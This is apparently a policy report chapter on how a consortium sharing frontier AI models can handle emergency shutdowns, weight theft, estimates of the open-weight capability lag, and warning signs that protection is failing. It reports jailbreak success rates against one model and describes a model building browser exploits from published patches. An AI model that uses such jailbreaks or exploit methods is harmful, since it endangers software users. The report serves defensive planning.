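In 35 seconds, 10,000 conversations running at 50 tokens a second each would produce 17.5 million tokens, nearly three times what a narrow copying effort might need. But the decision to shut down usually takes much longer than the shutdown. According to TechSpot, OpenAI set a target in August of raising an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and required a pause if staff couldn't rule out a breach within another 30. In that hour, the same 10,000 conversations could produce 1.8 billion tokens. If a Collaborative's duty officer had to telephone 20 governments first, the calls would take far more time than a faster shutdown could save.

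Shutting down a model is most useful while the harm depends on it. If an attacker is using hosted AI agents to break into a power company, shutting down the model stops them. If a member is collecting the model's answers to train its own, it keeps the answers it has but gets no more, including from later versions. A sealed model at a member's site would take longer to stop. If its permission to run were renewed only once a week, the member could keep using it for up to seven days.

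Once the model's answers have spread, the Collaborative has to deal with their contents. If an answer contains an attack program, the Collaborative can warn the maker of the software it targets and help users install the patch, though it can't erase the program from someone's computer. Logs of what the model wrote make this possible, so the operator should preserve them during a shutdown. A copied chemistry procedure is harder to counter because there may be no equivalent of a patch.

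If someone has stolen the weights, closing the hosted service does not disable the stolen copy. It may help the thief, because the thief's targets would lose their best tool for finding and repairing flaws. The technical director should shut down the compromised site for as long as the intruder might still be inside, then restore defenders' access as soon as possible, perhaps extending it to more of them. Members should also stop sending new versions to the site and warn the organisations that the thief is most likely to attack.

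The Collaborative has to choose what happens when its control system fails. It makes sense for the model that finds flaws in power grids to refuse every request, since a saboteur might disable the controls to use it freely. The same rule would be harmful for a medical helpline, because an attacker could cut off millions of patients by breaking one central system. Services like the helpline should switch automatically to an older model on the member's own machines.

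## Estimating how much protection a design buys

Locked data centres, vetted users and emergency shutdowns can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but can't prevent it, because outsiders eventually develop the same capability themselves. The longest delay any protection can achieve is the lag between a frontier model reaching a capability and outsiders reaching it independently. If outsiders catch up in eight months, even perfect security delays the spread by only that long.

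### Why outsiders catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how developers with less money can keep catching up without overtaking the leaders. As chips get cheaper and algorithms get more out of each chip, the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls. More developers can then afford to reach that level (the "access effect"), and every developer can build a better model with the same budget (the "performance effect"). The performance effect also benefits the developers with the most computing power, so they tend to reach new capabilities first.

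Suppose the cost of reaching a given capability falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimate Ho and colleagues cited. If a leader spends $1 billion to reach a dangerous capability, a developer with $100 million can reach it two years later and one with $10 million four years later. After two years, the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. In general, a developer with 1/*r* of the leader's budget is 2 × log₁₀ *r* years behind.

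This formula assumes that followers work alone, but they also learn from the leaders through published research, recruitment and distillation. In October 2025 China had about 21 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States. The formula would put Chinese developers about 16 months behind, but most measurements put them about eight months behind or less. Costs may also be falling faster than tenfold every two years, or Chinese developers may devote more of their chips to training.

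Pilz and colleagues conclude that the leading developers should look for dangerous capabilities in their models and share what they learn, because they will usually encounter them first. Governments can then prepare defences before a capability spreads, or try to slow its spread if it is especially dangerous. A lead doesn't guarantee successful defence, though, because an attacker with last year's model can still break into a system that nobody has patched.

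### How researchers measure the lag

Most estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones. A rival company may match a new capability much sooner, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, but it can still control who uses its model.

The simplest method is to look up when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

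Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into an index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than it. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three in an earlier estimate covering January 2023 to October 2025.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, adapts a statistical method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

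1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))),

where e is about 2.718. A model therefore has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results, then compares each model's ability with those of earlier American models. In its May 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, a gap of that size means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

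Other estimates concern particular skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of cyber ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates how long open models take to match closed models on task length. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general and cyber ability and names the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched.

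| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The best available each day | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months, judging by release dates |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months, judging by release dates |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks |
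| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Several | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests can change the estimate of how far a model lags the frontier by months. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI put it eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 60. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so its scores on them may exaggerate its general ability. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to lead, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

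Researchers also use different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counts a model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average gap would grow from four months to six.

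The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. An estimate made on release day therefore gives the lag at its shortest, while Epoch AI's daily average includes the waits between releases.

All these methods can miss models that a company has restricted or kept to itself. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that laboratories may have reached a given level earlier than the public record shows, which would make the true lag longer. A Collaborative benefits from that extra time only if it gets the model early. If a company gives it a model two months after release, two months of the public lag have already passed.

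A reasonable planning range for the lag is three to eight months for general ability and four to seven months for hacking. AISI's range for hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025, and its later tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that the gap has "broadly held" since July. The Collaborative should plan its defences around the short end, because a defender who expects eight months and gets four will leave systems exposed. It also needs separate estimates for other dangers, since a lag measured on hacking tasks is weak evidence about skills in a virus laboratory.

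### What defenders can do with the time

The time a design buys is useful only if defenders finish something before outsiders catch up. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the head start defenders got from Mythos Preview is over. They judge GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, to be similarly skilled at building complete attacks. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

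Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the repair. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out the flaws from the repairs and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing and could steal files and passwords from someone who merely visited a web page.

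A Collaborative should therefore compare the lag with the total time defenders need to find flaws, repair them and install the repairs. If these steps take two, three and four months for a power grid's software, defenders need nine months, and an eight-month lag is too short even if nobody steals the model. The slow repairs in Project Glasswing suggest that paying for more engineers to install repairs might help more than adding another layer of security.

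To prepare for biological dangers, governments could use the time to improve the screening of DNA orders, stock protective equipment and develop faster tests for disease. Some of this would take years, so a lead of a few months would cover only the first steps. Testing institutes could also work out which safeguards fail and tell other developers before their models reach the same level.

### A worked example of custody and lead time

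The number of custodians affects how much of the lag a Collaborative can expect to keep. The example below uses illustrative inputs, because nobody knows how often custodians of frontier weights will lose them.

- *p* is the chance that one custodian loses the weights to a thief or a leak in a year. Here it is 3 per cent, or 0.03.
- *n* is the number of custodians, either 1 or 12.
- *T* is the lag in years.
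- *t* is the time in years since the Collaborative received the model.
- Λ, the Greek capital lambda, is the combined rate of loss per year for all the custodians.
- ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses powers of e.

If losses are independent, all *n* custodians keep the weights safe for a year with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As with leaks among members, the chance of at least one loss is therefore

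1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This is 3 per cent with one custodian. With twelve it is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31 per cent.

For a period of *t* years, the chance of no loss is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *nt*. Writing this as e^(−Λ*t*) makes the next step easier, and the two expressions are equal if

Λ = −*n* · ln(1 − *p*).

Λ is about 0.030 with one custodian and 0.366 with twelve.

The Collaborative's exclusivity ends when a custodian first loses the weights or when outsiders catch up at time *T*, whichever happens sooner. To find its average length, add up the chance that the weights are still safe at every moment from 0 to *T*:

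expected exclusivity = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−Λ*t*) d*t* = (1 − e^(−Λ*T*)) / Λ.

With twelve custodians and a lag of 8 months, *T* is 0.667 years and Λ*T* is about 0.244. The formula gives 0.592 years, or 7.1 months.

| Lag | Custodians | Chance of a loss before outsiders catch up | Expected exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1 | 2 per cent | 7.9 months |
| 8 months | 12 | 22 per cent | 7.1 months |
| 36 months | 1 | 9 per cent | 34 months |
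| 36 months | 12 | 67 per cent | 22 months |

Adding eleven custodians shortens the expected period of exclusivity by less than a month when the lead is 8 months, but by about a year when it is 36 months. Tight custody therefore matters most when the lead is long, because thieves have more time to succeed and an early theft wipes out more of the lead. When theft is unlikely, the expected time lost is roughly Λ*T*²/2, so doubling the lead roughly quadruples it.

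Outcomes vary widely around the average of 7.1 months. In 78 per cent of cases the Collaborative keeps its full eight-month lead, and in the other 22 per cent it loses about four months on average. Each new model also brings a new risk of loss. Over three years of successive eight-month leads, twelve custodians would still have a 67 per cent chance of losing at least one model, though each loss would be less damaging than losing a model with a three-year lead.

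A lead could become much longer if a developer made a breakthrough and kept the method secret, or if governments stopped the release of open-weight models. The Collaborative may not know how long its lead is when it receives a model, so it should start with few custodians.

### Testing the assumptions

Real losses aren't independent. Custodians may use the same software, suppliers and contractors, so one flaw could expose them all. If a shared weakness has a 2 per cent yearly chance of exposing every site, and each site also has a separate 1 per cent chance of loss, each custodian's total risk is still about 3 per cent. But the chance of at least one loss among twelve is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99¹², or about 13 per cent, compared with 31 per cent if losses were independent. For a given *p*, shared causes of this kind make the simple formula overstate the chance of at least one loss.

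Weaker security at one custodian raises the overall risk. If eleven custodians each have a 3 per cent yearly risk of loss and the twelfth has a 20 per cent risk, the chance of at least one loss in a year is about 43 per cent, compared with 31 per cent if all twelve have a 3 per cent risk. A central site isn't automatically safer. If a leading intelligence service makes it a priority and raises its yearly risk to 31 per cent, it is no safer than twelve sites with a 3 per cent risk each.

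A clean record would be weak evidence about *p*. Suppose twelve custodians go three years without a known loss. If each had an 8 per cent risk of loss a year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of a record that good, so it couldn't firmly rule out a risk well above 3 per cent. The record could also look clean because a theft went undetected.

The formula also counts a month lost to a thief the same as a month lost to an open release, but the month lost to a thief may be more harmful. A thief has probably chosen targets already and can start attacking the same day. With an open release, defenders know about the model and can use it themselves, while many attackers need time to learn how to use it. If the Collaborative judges a month of secret possession to be three times as harmful, twelve custodians take away the equivalent of about 2.7 months of an eight-month lead. That is a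 good reason to limit custodians even when the lead is short. A lower weight could be justified if a state stole the model and kept it to itself, because other attackers would not have it.

The lag isn't fixed, because members can shorten it by distilling the model or taking home training methods. If copying cut the lag from 8 months to 6, expected exclusivity with one custodian would fall from 7.9 months to just under 6. That is more than twice the loss from adding eleven custodians. If copying does shorten the lag that much, limits on copying through outputs may deserve as much money as vaults and guards.

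### Signs that a design is failing

A Collaborative can track signs that its protection is weaker than its members believe, even though it can't observe the true risk of theft or know when outsiders will catch up. It should agree on thresholds and responses before it shares a model, and have someone other than the operator take the measurements. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Warning sign | How to measure it |
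|---|---|
| Outsiders catch up before defenders finish | Run the same private tests on each major open-weight model, and compare the lag with the median time from finding a flaw to installing its repair |
| The list of unrepaired flaws keeps growing | Count serious flaws found and repairs installed each month; act if the first number exceeds the second for three months |
| Staff can't account for outgoing data | Compare the bytes leaving the site with the size of the answers the model produced; investigate any gap larger than 1 per cent of the compressed weights |
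| Test thieves succeed | Hire teams to steal a harmless file as large as the weights. One success calls for repairs, but ten failures still leave room for a success rate of about 26 per cent |
| Access spreads beyond the plan | Count the copies of the weights, the people who can reach them and the contractors' accounts every month |
| A member's answers turn up in another model | Test newly released models for each member's watermark |
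| Jailbreaks outlast the response to them | Record the hours from the first report of a serious jailbreak to a working block, and test whether old techniques work again after updates |
| Outsiders discover breaches first | Record who noticed each incident and how many days passed before every member knew; more than one outside discovery in a year suggests poor monitoring |
| Members resist checks | Count late, restricted and refused inspections for each member |
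| Emergency controls are too slow | Hold unannounced drills, and time both the shutdown and the switch to reserve models |
| Members take frontier risks for ordinary benefits | Give a sample of approved tasks to an open-weight model; if it does 90 per cent of them equally well, move that work off the frontier model |
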